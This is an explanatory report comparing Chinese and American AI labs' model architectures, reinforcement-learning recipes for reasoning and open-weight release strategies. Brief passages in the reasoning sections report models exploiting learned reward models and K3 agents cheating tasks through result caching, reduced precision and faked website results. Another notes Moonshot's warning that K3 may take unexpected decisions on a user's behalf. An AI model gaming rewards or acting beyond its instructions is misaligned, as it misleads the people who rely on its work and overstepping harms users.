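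Later versions manage this limited space better. Mamba-2, which researchers at Princeton and Carnegie Mellon published in 2024, multiplies S by a decay factor before each update, so older material fades. Gated DeltaNet, which researchers at MIT and Nvidia published in December 2024, also corrects what is already in the memory:

S ← αS + β(v − αSk)kᵀ

Here α is the decay factor and αSk is the value that the decayed memory returns for the new key. The update writes only the difference between the new value v and αSk. If β is 1 and the key has length 1, the memory then returns v for that key instead of the old value.

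Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) refines Gated DeltaNet by giving each dimension of the key its own decay factor, so one head can discard some information quickly and keep other information. KDA also sets a lower bound on the decay to keep the calculation stable, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026).

A fixed-size memory can't hold every detail of a million tokens, so labs combine linear layers with some ordinary attention layers. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 12 attention layers and 48 Mamba-2 layers. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has 15 attention layers and 45 Gated DeltaNet layers, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 24 MLA layers and 69 KDA layers. Qwen3.5 and K3 have almost the same proportions as Muse Spark Open and Marin's model, with about three lower-compute layers for every layer that can attend to the whole text. The American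 labs mostly use sliding windows for the lower-compute layers, while Alibaba and Moonshot use linear attention.

### The cache at a million tokens

Kimi K3's 24 MLA layers store 27 KiB per token, so a full-length text of 1,048,576 tokens takes 27 GiB.

Raschka's figure of 248 KiB per token for Muse Spark Open, which makes Meta's model look nine times as demanding, seems to include the local layers, whose caches stop growing once the window is full. The figure equals 4 KiB for each of the model's 62 layers. The entry for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 supports this reading. MiMo has eight KV heads in each local layer and four in each global layer, with 192 numbers per key and 128 per value. That comes to 195 KiB for its 39 local layers and 22.5 KiB for its nine global ones, which add up to the listed 217.5 KiB.

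Glimmer has the same number of KV heads in its local and global layers. If Muse Spark Open does too, its 16 global layers store 64 KiB per token, or 64 GiB for a full-length text. If it also uses Glimmer's window of 2,048 tokens, the local layers would add less than half a GiB.

The table's figures exclude caches that stop growing and are calculated at 16 bits per number. DeepSeek stores most of V4's cache entries at eight bits, so V4's actual figure is slightly more than half the one shown.

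| Model | Country | Layers whose cache keeps growing | Other layers that move information between tokens | Cache at 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | China | 78 MLA with DSA | none | 93 GiB |
| Muse Spark Open | US | 16 GQA | 46 sliding-window | about 64 GiB (inferred) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 24 MLA with DSA | 69 KDA | 33 GiB |
| Qwen3.5 | China | 15 GQA | 45 Gated DeltaNet | 30 GiB |
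| Kimi K3 | China | 24 MLA | 69 KDA | 27 GiB |
| MiMo-V2.5 | China | 9 GQA | 39 sliding-window | 22.5 GiB |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | US | 12 GQA | 48 Mamba-2 | 12 GiB |
| DeepSeek V4 | China | 61 compressed | none | 9.6 GiB |

The ranking doesn't follow nationality. Tencent's Hy4 needs the most memory of the eight because it relies on sparse attention in every layer, which saves computation but not memory. MiMo uses no compression but needs less memory than K3 because it has so few global layers. However, a model with fewer global layers may be worse at finding a detail far back in the text, which the table doesn't measure.

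### Connections between layers

Labs have also begun to change the residual connection, which carries a token's vector past each layer and adds the layer's output to it. In a standard transformer, every output has equal weight in this running sum. The sum grows with depth, so each layer's share shrinks, a problem that Moonshot calls dilution.

Hyper-connections, which researchers at ByteDance proposed in 2024, carry several vectors per token instead of one. If the rows of a matrix X hold these parallel streams, a layer F updates them as follows:

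X ← BX + C·F(AX)

A combines the streams into a single input for the layer, C distributes the layer's output among the streams, and B mixes the streams with one another. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many of these layers. For example, if B enlarged the streams by 10% at each layer, 61 layers would enlarge them more than 300-fold.

DeepSeek's remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), allows no negative entries in B and makes every row and column sum to 1. Such a matrix can't enlarge the streams overall, and neither can a product of such matrices. To produce one, the model takes the exponential of each raw entry, then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. DeepSeek's V4, Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash and Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash all use mHC, and Tencent's Hy4 uses a variant with four streams.

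Moonshot's attention residuals keep a single stream but let each layer choose how much to take from the earlier ones. Raschka, in *Attention Residuals*, gives the input to layer l as a weighted sum of the earlier outputs vᵢ, where v₀ is the token's original vector:

hₗ = Σᵢ αᵢₗvᵢ

Each layer has a learned vector that serves as a query. The weights αᵢₗ come from comparing this vector with the earlier outputs, so they can differ from token to token. Storing every output would take a lot of memory, so the practical version divides the layers into about eight blocks, with ordinary addition inside each block and learned weights between blocks.

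To test the method, Moonshot trained two 48-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 1.4 trillion tokens each, one with ordinary residuals and one with attention residuals. The model with attention residuals matched or beat the other on every benchmark Moonshot reported, though the gains were modest. The method added about 4% overhead in training and 2% in use. Moonshot then used it in Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

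An American company, Thinking Machines Lab, adopted attention residuals a few months later. On 5 November, its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced a model with 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, and promised the weights for the following week. The model of that size in Raschka's gallery, dated 12 November, has attention residuals across eight blocks of six layers. K3 also has eight blocks. Thinking Machines would not have had to wait for K3 to copy the design, because Moonshot had already published a paper describing the method and the number of blocks it preferred.

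Inkling 2 Small also has a module called DSpark, which drafts several tokens ahead for the main model to check. DeepSeek had used DSpark two months earlier in a model described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). But for attention between tokens, Inkling 2 Small keeps sliding windows and GQA, like most of its American peers.

### Muon and multi-token prediction

Muon is an optimiser, so it belongs to the training recipe rather than the architecture, but it spread in much the same way. AdamW, the long-standing default, calculates a separate step size for each parameter, while Muon calculates the update for a whole weight matrix together. It accumulates recent gradients, which indicate how to change the weights to reduce the error, in a matrix. It then evens out the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts in different directions. This prevents a few directions from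 dominating the update.

Calculating singular values exactly would be slow, so Muon repeatedly applies a polynomial that changes each singular value σ to aσ + bσ³ + cσ⁵. DeepSeek runs eight steps with coefficients that raise small values quickly, then two with gentler ones. The fast coefficients raise a value of 0.1 to 0.34 and then to 0.99, but a third step lowers it to 0.71. The gentler coefficients would then raise it to 0.97 and 1.00.

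Keller Jordan and colleagues in the United States introduced the Muon optimiser in late 2024. Moonshot adapted it for language models within months and used a version called MuonClip for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 in July 2025. MuonClip regularly rescales parts of the attention mechanism to keep training stable, and Moonshot said it substantially outperformed AdamW, according to The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek*. DeepSeek switched most of V4 to Muon but left out Moonshot's rescaling, because V4 already normalises its queries and keys.

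Multi-token prediction spread from an American company to a Chinese one, and then to other American developers. A small extra module learns to predict tokens beyond the next one, which gives the model more to learn from in training. When the model generates text, the module can propose several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them in one pass. Researchers at Meta published a version in April 2024. DeepSeek used the technique in V3 that December and kept it unchanged in V4. It has since appeared in American models including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, in March 2026, and the first Inkling model, in July. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* credits it with making Inkling's generation faster.

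### Where the shared components came from

The table traces nine components. The lag is the time from a component's first publication to the release of the first model abroad that used it, except for attention residuals, where it is counted from K3's release. Adopters from 2026 are the earliest in Raschka's gallery, so earlier ones may exist. The closed American models could also have used any of these components without anyone outside knowing.

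| Component | Origin | First large use | First adopter abroad | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek, May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | Mistral Large 3, France, Dec 2025 | 19 |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | DeepSeek, Sep 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2-Exp, Sep 2025 | Mistral Large 4, France, Oct 2026 | 13 |
| Gated DeltaNet | MIT and Nvidia, Dec 2024 | Qwen3-Next, Sep 2025 | Qwen3-Next, China, Sep 2025 | 9 |
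| Kimi Delta Attention | Moonshot, Oct 2025 | Kimi K3, Jul 2026 | Upstage's Solar model, South Korea, Jul 2026 | 9 |
| Gated attention | Alibaba, May 2025 | Qwen3-Next, Sep 2025 | Arcee's Trinity Large, US, Jan 2026 | 8 |
| Muon | Jordan and colleagues, US, late 2024 | Kimi K2, Jul 2025 | Moonshot's Moonlight, China, Feb 2025 | 2–4 |
| Multi-token prediction | Meta, Apr 2024 | DeepSeek V3, Dec 2024 | DeepSeek V3, China, Dec 2024 | 8 |
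| Manifold-constrained hyper-connections | DeepSeek, Dec 2025, from ByteDance's 2024 design | DeepSeek V4, Apr 2026 | Motif's 314B model, South Korea, Jul 2026 | 7 |
| Attention residuals | Moonshot, 2026 | Kimi K3, Jul 2026 | Inkling 2 Small, US, Nov 2026 | 3 |

Gated DeltaNet, Muon and multi-token prediction all began in American research, but their first large public uses were in Chinese models. Nvidia researchers helped invent Gated DeltaNet, but Nvidia's Nemotron models use Mamba-2 instead. The only American models in the gallery that clearly contain Gated DeltaNet are further-trained versions of Alibaba models.

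Gated attention is the clearest case of an attention component moving from China to the United States. It multiplies the output of each attention head by learned values between 0 and 1, which lets the layer suppress output that isn't useful for a given token. It works with almost any kind of attention, which probably helped it spread. Muse Spark Open, Marin's model and Inkling 2 Small all have it, as do Kimi K3 and Hy4.

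DeepSeek has also borrowed smaller parts from American work. V4's attention includes a learned "sink", an extra term exp(z) in the denominator of the attention weights. The weights on the tokens can then add up to less than 1, so a head can give the text almost no weight when nothing in it is relevant. *DeepSeek-V4* cites OpenAI's work from 2025 and an earlier academic paper for this.

American labs have been able to read about MLA since May 2024, but the first American model in the gallery to use it is AMD's small Instella-MoE, from July 2026. Ignorance is a harder explanation to support here, because Meta and Thinking Machines have adopted other recent Chinese ideas. They seem to have preferred GQA with sliding windows, possibly because it is simpler to run.

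### Where the designs still differ

Chinese labs have combined each other's attention methods more readily than American labs have adopted them. GLM-5.3-Flash, from August 2026, has 34 layers of Moonshot's KDA and 11 that combine DeepSeek's MLA and DSA, and it connects them with DeepSeek's mHC. Moonshot built DSA into K3.1 Pro. Hy4 and the June version of Z.ai's GLM-5 each have 78 MLA and DSA layers and use the same amount of cache per token. Both models also reuse one layer's choice of tokens in later layers, which reduces the indexer's work.

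Other Chinese companies, including MiniMax, Meituan and Alibaba, have developed their own forms of sparse attention. In February 2026, MiniMax deliberately used full attention in every layer of its M2.5 model instead of windows or linear layers. By June, its M3 model used MiniMax Sparse Attention in all but three layers, and its October model uses it in every layer.

Xiaomi is the main exception among the Chinese labs. MiMo-V2.5 combines GQA with sliding windows, much like the models from Meta and Google, though its window is only 128 tokens. The larger MiMo-V2.5-Pro has six local layers for every global one. StepFun used sliding windows with ordinary global layers in its February model, then made the global layers sparse in September. A similar change appeared the same month in a model derived from MiMo-V2.5, which replaces all nine global layers with a GQA version of DSA.

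Among American companies, Nvidia departs from the usual pattern with its Mamba-2 models, and AMD does so by using MLA. The closed flagships could differ more. Google and OpenAI both use sliding-window attention in their open models, so Gemini and GPT-6 may use it too.

DeepSeek has moved furthest from the common layout. V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, has a 20-layer encoder and a 20-layer decoder, and the decoder layers all read a cache made from the encoder's final output. Its cache grows by only about 3 KiB per token. The model also has 196 billion parameters in Engram, a store of learned vectors that it looks up using short runs of tokens. Alibaba and Meituan use similar lookup tables in recent models.

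More recently, American and Chinese labs began at almost the same time to release models that run some layers more than once, which adds computation without adding parameters. Nvidia released a small model in October 2026 that runs a shared group of 20 layers twice. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini, released on 20 November, runs its middle 12 layers three times, and Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released on 23 November, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice. Z.ai could not have copied Thinking Machines in three days. All three labs could have started from older research, since Google researchers published a transformer with repeated layers in 2018.

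## How did both sides come to train reasoning with reinforcement learning?

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and kept the training method secret. In January 2025 DeepSeek and Moonshot each published a method that gave similar results, and American researchers were using DeepSeek's within days. Labs in both countries have since revised that method, often building on each other's changes.

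### What OpenAI revealed

OpenAI reported that o1, given one attempt per problem, solved 74% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI attributed the difference to large-scale reinforcement learning, and its charts showed that accuracy rose with both more of this training and more time to reason before answering.

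The announcement left out the algorithm, the rewards and the training data. OpenAI also showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Rivals knew that the general approach worked and roughly how large the gains could be, but they had to work out the details themselves.

### The earlier roots

Much of what both sides needed was already public. OpenAI researchers published proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement-learning algorithm, in 2017. OpenAI later used it to train language models on human preferences. People compared pairs of answers, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and PPO shifted the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. PPO also needs a value model, which estimates the expected reward for a half-written answer and is often as large as the language model.

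In February 2024, DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in its paper on DeepSeekMath, a small mathematics model. GRPO compares several answers to the same question instead of using a value model. DeepSeekMath still used a learned reward model to score the answers.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, made the opposite change in Tülu 3, released in November 2024. It kept PPO and the value model, but for some tasks replaced the reward model with a program that checked, for example, whether the answer to a maths problem was correct or whether a reply stayed within a word limit. Ai2 called this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

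DeepSeek's R1 later combined GRPO with verifiable rewards, but DeepSeek is unlikely to have taken the idea from Tülu 3. It released a preview of R1 in the same month as Tülu 3, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. The preview performed about as well as an early version of o1 on several maths benchmarks and, unlike o1, showed its reasoning, as *Reasoning Revealed* noted at the time.

### How GRPO works

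For each question q, the model writes a group of G answers, o₁ to o_G, and each answer receives a reward rᵢ. GRPO converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose the model writes eight answers. Two are correct and earn 1, and the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Training makes the two correct answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65, so a correct answer gets more weight when it is rarer. If all eight were correct or all eight wrong, the rewards would not differ and the model would learn nothing from the question.

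The full objective, which training tries to maximise, is:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ [min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD]

ρᵢ is the probability of answer oᵢ under the current model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function, which comes from PPO, keeps ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, training stops pushing up the probability of a correct answer once it has become 20% more likely, which limits how much one batch of answers can change the model. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

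### The R1-Zero experiment

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's paper in *Nature*, describes a test of how far this method could go without human examples. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3 Base, which had only been pretrained. They skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

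DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, in separate tags, but gave no advice on how to reason. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for using the tags. A program compared maths answers with known results and ran code against test cases. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models here because it had found that, in large-scale training, the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

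In each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, slightly above the figure OpenAI had reported for o1. When the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, accuracy reached 86.7%.

The answers also grew longer during training. The model increasingly checked its own work, went back over earlier steps and tried other approaches, although DeepSeek did not directly reward any of this. At one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step. Length itself seems to have mattered, since both accuracy and average length jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200.

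It is less certain how much of this was new to the model. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the base model already had to be decent at guessing. If the right answer is among its 15 most probable guesses, training can make it the most probable one. The arithmetic of GRPO supports this. A model that solves a question 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, so it nearly always has something to learn from, but the chance is less than 2% if it solves the question only once in a thousand attempts.

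Later experiments have produced mixed evidence on whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. In March 2025, a team in Singapore found that DeepSeek-V3 Base sometimes reconsidered its steps before any reinforcement learning. The team also traced part of the growth in answer length to GRPO. In its original form, GRPO averages the loss over an answer's tokens, so it penalises each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is long. Researchers at Tsinghua University found that base models could match their reinforcement-trained versions if allowed enough attempts per question. But Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and reported that it solved some problems that the base model failed on every attempt. On this evidence, R1-Zero's training mainly made existing abilities reliable, and longer training may add some new ones.

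### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model did poorly at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek's January preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the longer process that produced R1. DeepSeek first fine-tuned on thousands of readable examples of reasoning, some of which were R1-Zero outputs that human annotators had cleaned up. It then used reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. After that, it fine-tuned on a larger set of about 800,000 samples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of such methods. The last step was reinforcement learning on tasks of all kinds.

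The table shows the scores after each stage, using figures from Guo and colleagues. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 approximates users' preferences.

| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
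| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on readable examples | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on the larger set | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on all tasks | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Dev1, the version that had only imitated the readable examples, scored 19 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME, and the next round of reinforcement learning recovered 15 of them. Even the finished R1 did worse than R1-Zero on the science questions. Human examples made the model far more useful, but they seem to have weakened its reasoning somewhat.

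DeepSeek had to bring back learned reward models for the last stage, because no program can check whether a reply is helpful. It used them only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, since longer use led the model to exploit them.

### Was R1 an independent discovery?

Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1, 20 January 2025. The model was also trained with checkable rewards and no value model, and Moonshot reported that it scored 77.5% on AIME 2024. Its training algorithm differed from GRPO but also compared each answer's reward with the average for the same question. Moonshot fine-tuned the model on examples of long reasoning before reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did for R1 but not for R1-Zero.

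Neither company could have copied this part from R1 or k1.5 at the last minute, and neither had access to a description of OpenAI's method. DeepSeek also tried tree search, which explores many partial solutions, and rewards for individual steps. Outsiders suspected at the time that OpenAI used these two techniques, but DeepSeek gave up on both. It would have had less need for such experiments if it had already known OpenAI's method. Most likely, both Chinese labs concluded from o1 that the goal was within reach and worked out the rest from public research and their own trials.

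The harder objection is that R1's base model may have already learned from OpenAI's models. After R1 came out, media reported that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained on those models' outputs. DeepSeek told the referees of the *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages in its pretraining data included AI-written text, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In the paper's supplement, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek describes the data as web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers from OpenAI models, and denies deliberately adding any such answers in the final phase of pretraining.

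This answer applies better to the reasoning training than to the base model. Since o1 hid its full reasoning, the web can't have held many genuine examples of it for DeepSeek-V3 Base to learn from. But the web could have held ordinary GPT-4o solutions that made the base model more likely to produce correct answers, and DeepSeek hasn't published the data needed to determine how much they helped. Stanford CRFM gave the company no credit for its disclosure of how it acquired data.

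Two outside researchers whom Scientific American interviewed were inclined to believe DeepSeek. Huan Sun of Ohio State University found the rebuttal as convincing as a publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, couldn't rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI examples, but said other labs' replications suggested its recipe didn't need them.

Within days of R1's release, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced some of its behaviour in a small model on a number puzzle, for less than $30 of computing. In February another Berkeley team took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers and used GRPO to train it further, reaching 43% on AIME 2024.

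But many replications used Alibaba's Qwen models, which were unusually easy to improve. Researchers at the University of Washington and Ai2 raised one Qwen model's score on a maths benchmark by 21 points by training it with random rewards, compared with 29 points with correct rewards. Other model families gained little or nothing from random rewards. The replications therefore show that the algorithm works on a suitable base model, but not how the base model became suitable.

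### Revisions to the recipe

ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, in March 2025. GRPO clips updates so that, with ε at 0.2, a single update can raise a token's probability from 0.01 only to 0.012, which makes it hard for unusual ideas to become more likely. DAPO keeps the lower clipping limit but raises the upper one to 0.28. It also discards questions that the model always or never solves, since it learns nothing from them, and gives every token in a batch equal weight. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 50% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reached 47% by applying R1-Zero's method to the same base model, with about twice as many training steps.

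Alibaba's GSPO, from July 2025, deals with a problem that mixture-of-experts models make worse. In practice GRPO calculates ρ separately for each token, and after an update the router may send the same token to different experts, which can change its probability sharply. Alibaba found that about 10% of the chosen experts changed with each update in one of its models. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer:

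sᵢ = (π_new(oᵢ|q) / π_old(oᵢ|q))^(1/|oᵢ|)

where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so a few erratic tokens have much less effect. Here a choice of architecture that both countries share led to a change in training, and any lab that trains a large mixture-of-experts model with GRPO would run into the same difficulty.

American researchers contributed the most thorough study of how this training scales. In October 2025 a group led by Meta reported experiments that had used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. It found that accuracy R follows an S-shaped curve as the computation C increases:

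R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting accuracy, A is the ceiling, B controls how steeply accuracy rises, and C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half its eventual gain. The group used the curve to predict the result of a 100,000-GPU-hour run from its early part. Some choices, such as the loss function and the numerical precision of the final layer, changed the ceiling, while many others only changed how fast the model approached it. The group's recommended recipe follows the Chinese company MiniMax on both the loss function and the precision, which MiniMax had published four months earlier.

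### Agents in sandboxes

R1 couldn't use tools such as search engines or calculators, and DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took too long to evaluate. Labs have since extended reinforcement learning to agents, which act over many steps in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where they can run commands safely. The reward depends on the outcome, such as whether a program passes its tests.

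OpenAI said in 2025 that it had trained its Deep Research agent and its coding agent Codex with reinforcement learning on realistic tasks. *Kimi K2* reports that Moonshot did something similar that July, training K2 jointly in real and synthetic environments. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) introduced Agent Swarm, in which the model divides a task into parts and runs them at the same time.

Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes to train and evaluate Kimi K3. Earlier sandboxes shared parts of the host's operating system, and aggressive agents had crashed it, so Moonshot gave each K3 agent its own small virtual machine. Codepointer reports that a sandbox can spend 98% of its lifetime waiting for the model's computation. To avoid leaving machines idle, Moonshot's system saves a sandbox in 133 milliseconds, shuts it down while the model is working and restores it in 49 milliseconds. The system can also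 copy a finished sandbox so that the grading program can't alter the original.

Long tasks also create a statistical problem, because some attempts finish much sooner than others. Moonshot pauses the slow ones once enough have finished and resumes them in the next round, as it did for k1.5. DeepSeek had a related problem when hardware failures or more urgent jobs interrupted V4's training. If its system had restarted unfinished answers, short answers would have been more likely to finish, and the model would have learned to write less. *DeepSeek-V4* says the system instead logs every token as the model writes it and continues from the last one.

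As the tasks have grown, so have the opportunities to cheat. K3's training penalised programs that ran faster by storing earlier results or reducing numerical precision, and gave no reward for websites that faked the required result. Moonshot AI also warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, a side effect it attributes to the emphasis on long, difficult tasks in training.

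### Merging specialists into one model

Training one model on everything at once can improve some skills at the expense of others. DeepSeek therefore trained separate specialist models for V4 in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, using fine-tuning and then GRPO for each. It varied the length penalty to produce models that reason briefly or at great length. Where answers were hard to check, the model graded its own answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improved its grading too.

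DeepSeek then combined more than ten of these specialists through on-policy distillation, which entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement-learning stage it had used for V3.2. The student writes an answer, and at each token the system compares the student's probabilities p with the probabilities t of the relevant teacher:

D = Σᵥ p(v) log(p(v)/t(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and training reduces D. Suppose two tokens are possible. The student gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the teacher gives each 0.5, so D is 0.19. Another method needs less computation because it scores only the token the student wrote, using log(t/p) as the reward. The reward is −0.47 if the student wrote the likelier token and +0.92 if it wrote the other. The average reward is −0.19, which equals −D, but individual rewards vary widely.

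DeepSeek found that this variation often made training unstable, so it used the probabilities for the full vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Storing them for every teacher would have taken too much space, so DeepSeek saved each teacher's last internal vector and recalculated the probabilities when it needed them.

Moonshot used nine teachers for K3, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* notes that Moonshot built all nine itself, so this differs from training on a rival's outputs. To set the level of effort, Moonshot gave each problem a token budget and assigned a reward of −1 when the model exceeded it, then lowered the budget to get the faster models. To merge the teachers, it chose the token-by-token reward, which needed less computation, but limited the reward's size.

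Researchers in both countries helped develop on-policy distillation. Google DeepMind researchers published a version in June 2023, the same month that researchers at Tsinghua University and Microsoft published MiniLLM. Alibaba used the method for its smaller Qwen3 models in 2025 and reported better results than reinforcement learning at about a tenth of the GPU-hours. Thinking Machines Lab built on that result in an essay that October, and *DeepSeek-V4* cites both the essay and MiniLLM. Xiaomi had used several teacher models at once in December 2025, and Nvidia did the same for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

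### The American reports, and what the closed labs withhold

Ai2's Olmo 3, from November 2025, has the most complete public record of any American reasoning model, including its training data and code. For reinforcement learning, Ai2 used GRPO with several changes taken from DAPO and the Singapore team's work, including the higher clipping limit. Chinese reasoning models generated many of the examples used for fine-tuning. Nvidia also used GRPO for Nemotron 3 Nano, the smallest model in its series, and trained it on maths, coding, tool use and other tasks at the same time.

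The table compares these recipes with the two Chinese ones.

| Model | Country | Reinforcement learning | How the lab combined skills | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | China | GRPO for each specialist | Distillation from more than ten teachers | unpublished |
| Kimi K3 | China | Nine models, by domain and effort | Distillation from nine teachers | unpublished |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | US | Used before distillation | Distillation from several teachers | partly published |
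| Olmo 3 Think | US | Modified GRPO | One run on mixed tasks | published |
| gpt-oss | US | Similar to that of OpenAI's o3 | unpublished | unpublished |

In this respect, Nemotron 3 Ultra is closer to DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 than to Olmo 3. Scale may be part of the reason. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and Ai2 has a small budget, so a single run on mixed tasks was presumably easier to manage than training a set of specialists.

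OpenAI gives much less detail about gpt-oss. It says that the post-training resembled that of o3, its reasoning model from April 2025, and that gpt-oss learned to use tools and to reason at three levels of effort. OpenAI said that it had trained o3 with ten times as much computation as o1 and that performance had kept improving. Google and Anthropic have also confirmed that they use reinforcement learning for their reasoning models.

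None of the three has published the full training method for a flagship model, so outsiders don't know whether they use anything like GRPO or merge specialist models, how they reward work that no program can check, or which environments their agents train in. They may have reached the same methods as DeepSeek and Moonshot, perhaps earlier, or found better ones.

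## Why do labs in both countries release open weights?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and a growing number of American companies let anyone download theirs. Large models are expensive to train, so companies that give them away presumably expect something in return. Their reasons seem to depend more on how they make money than on which country they are in, although a shortage of chips gives Chinese labs an extra reason.

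### From Llama to Ergo

Meta set the pattern in 2023. It offered the first Llama model only to approved researchers, but someone leaked the weights within about a week, and that July Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use. Only companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for permission. When OpenAI blocked Chinese users in July 2024, programmers in China turned to open systems, mostly Meta's at the time, according to The Star's *China is spending billions to become an AI superpower* (2025).

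Chinese labs took the lead in open-weight models in 2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. In a July weblog entry, Willison (2026) called it undeniable that the best open-weight models now came from China, after a month of strong releases from Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. He had warned in April that Llama's restrictive licence was becoming a liability because developers had good alternatives.

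OpenAI's gpt-oss followed on 5 August 2025, probably in part because of DeepSeek's success. Days after R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been on the wrong side of history on open source, but that changing this was not its highest priority. In December Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Nano together with most of its training data. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#17)*, counted Nemotron and the start-up Arcee's models as signs of renewed American motivation to release open models.

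Meta changed course twice. It launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without weights and offered only a private preview to selected partners. Fortune (2026) described this as more proprietary than its rivals' paid models. *Life After Llama* reported that the decision worried developers who had built projects on Llama. In August Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and Meta promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. It released the smaller Muse Glimmer at the same time and Muse Spark Open in October. Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December.

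### What the labs gain

Open weights let Chinese labs reach more users than their own chips can serve. After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand came so close to the company's capacity that it temporarily stopped taking new subscribers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheaper, open and intelligent*. Once Moonshot released the weights, other companies could run the model on their own hardware, and Willison found seven offering it the same day on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

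This helps much less with training, because a lab needs the chips before it has any weights to release. Moonshot relies heavily on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips, according to an analyst in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said its major releases, now about six months apart, could be more than a year apart if it lost all access to those data centres.

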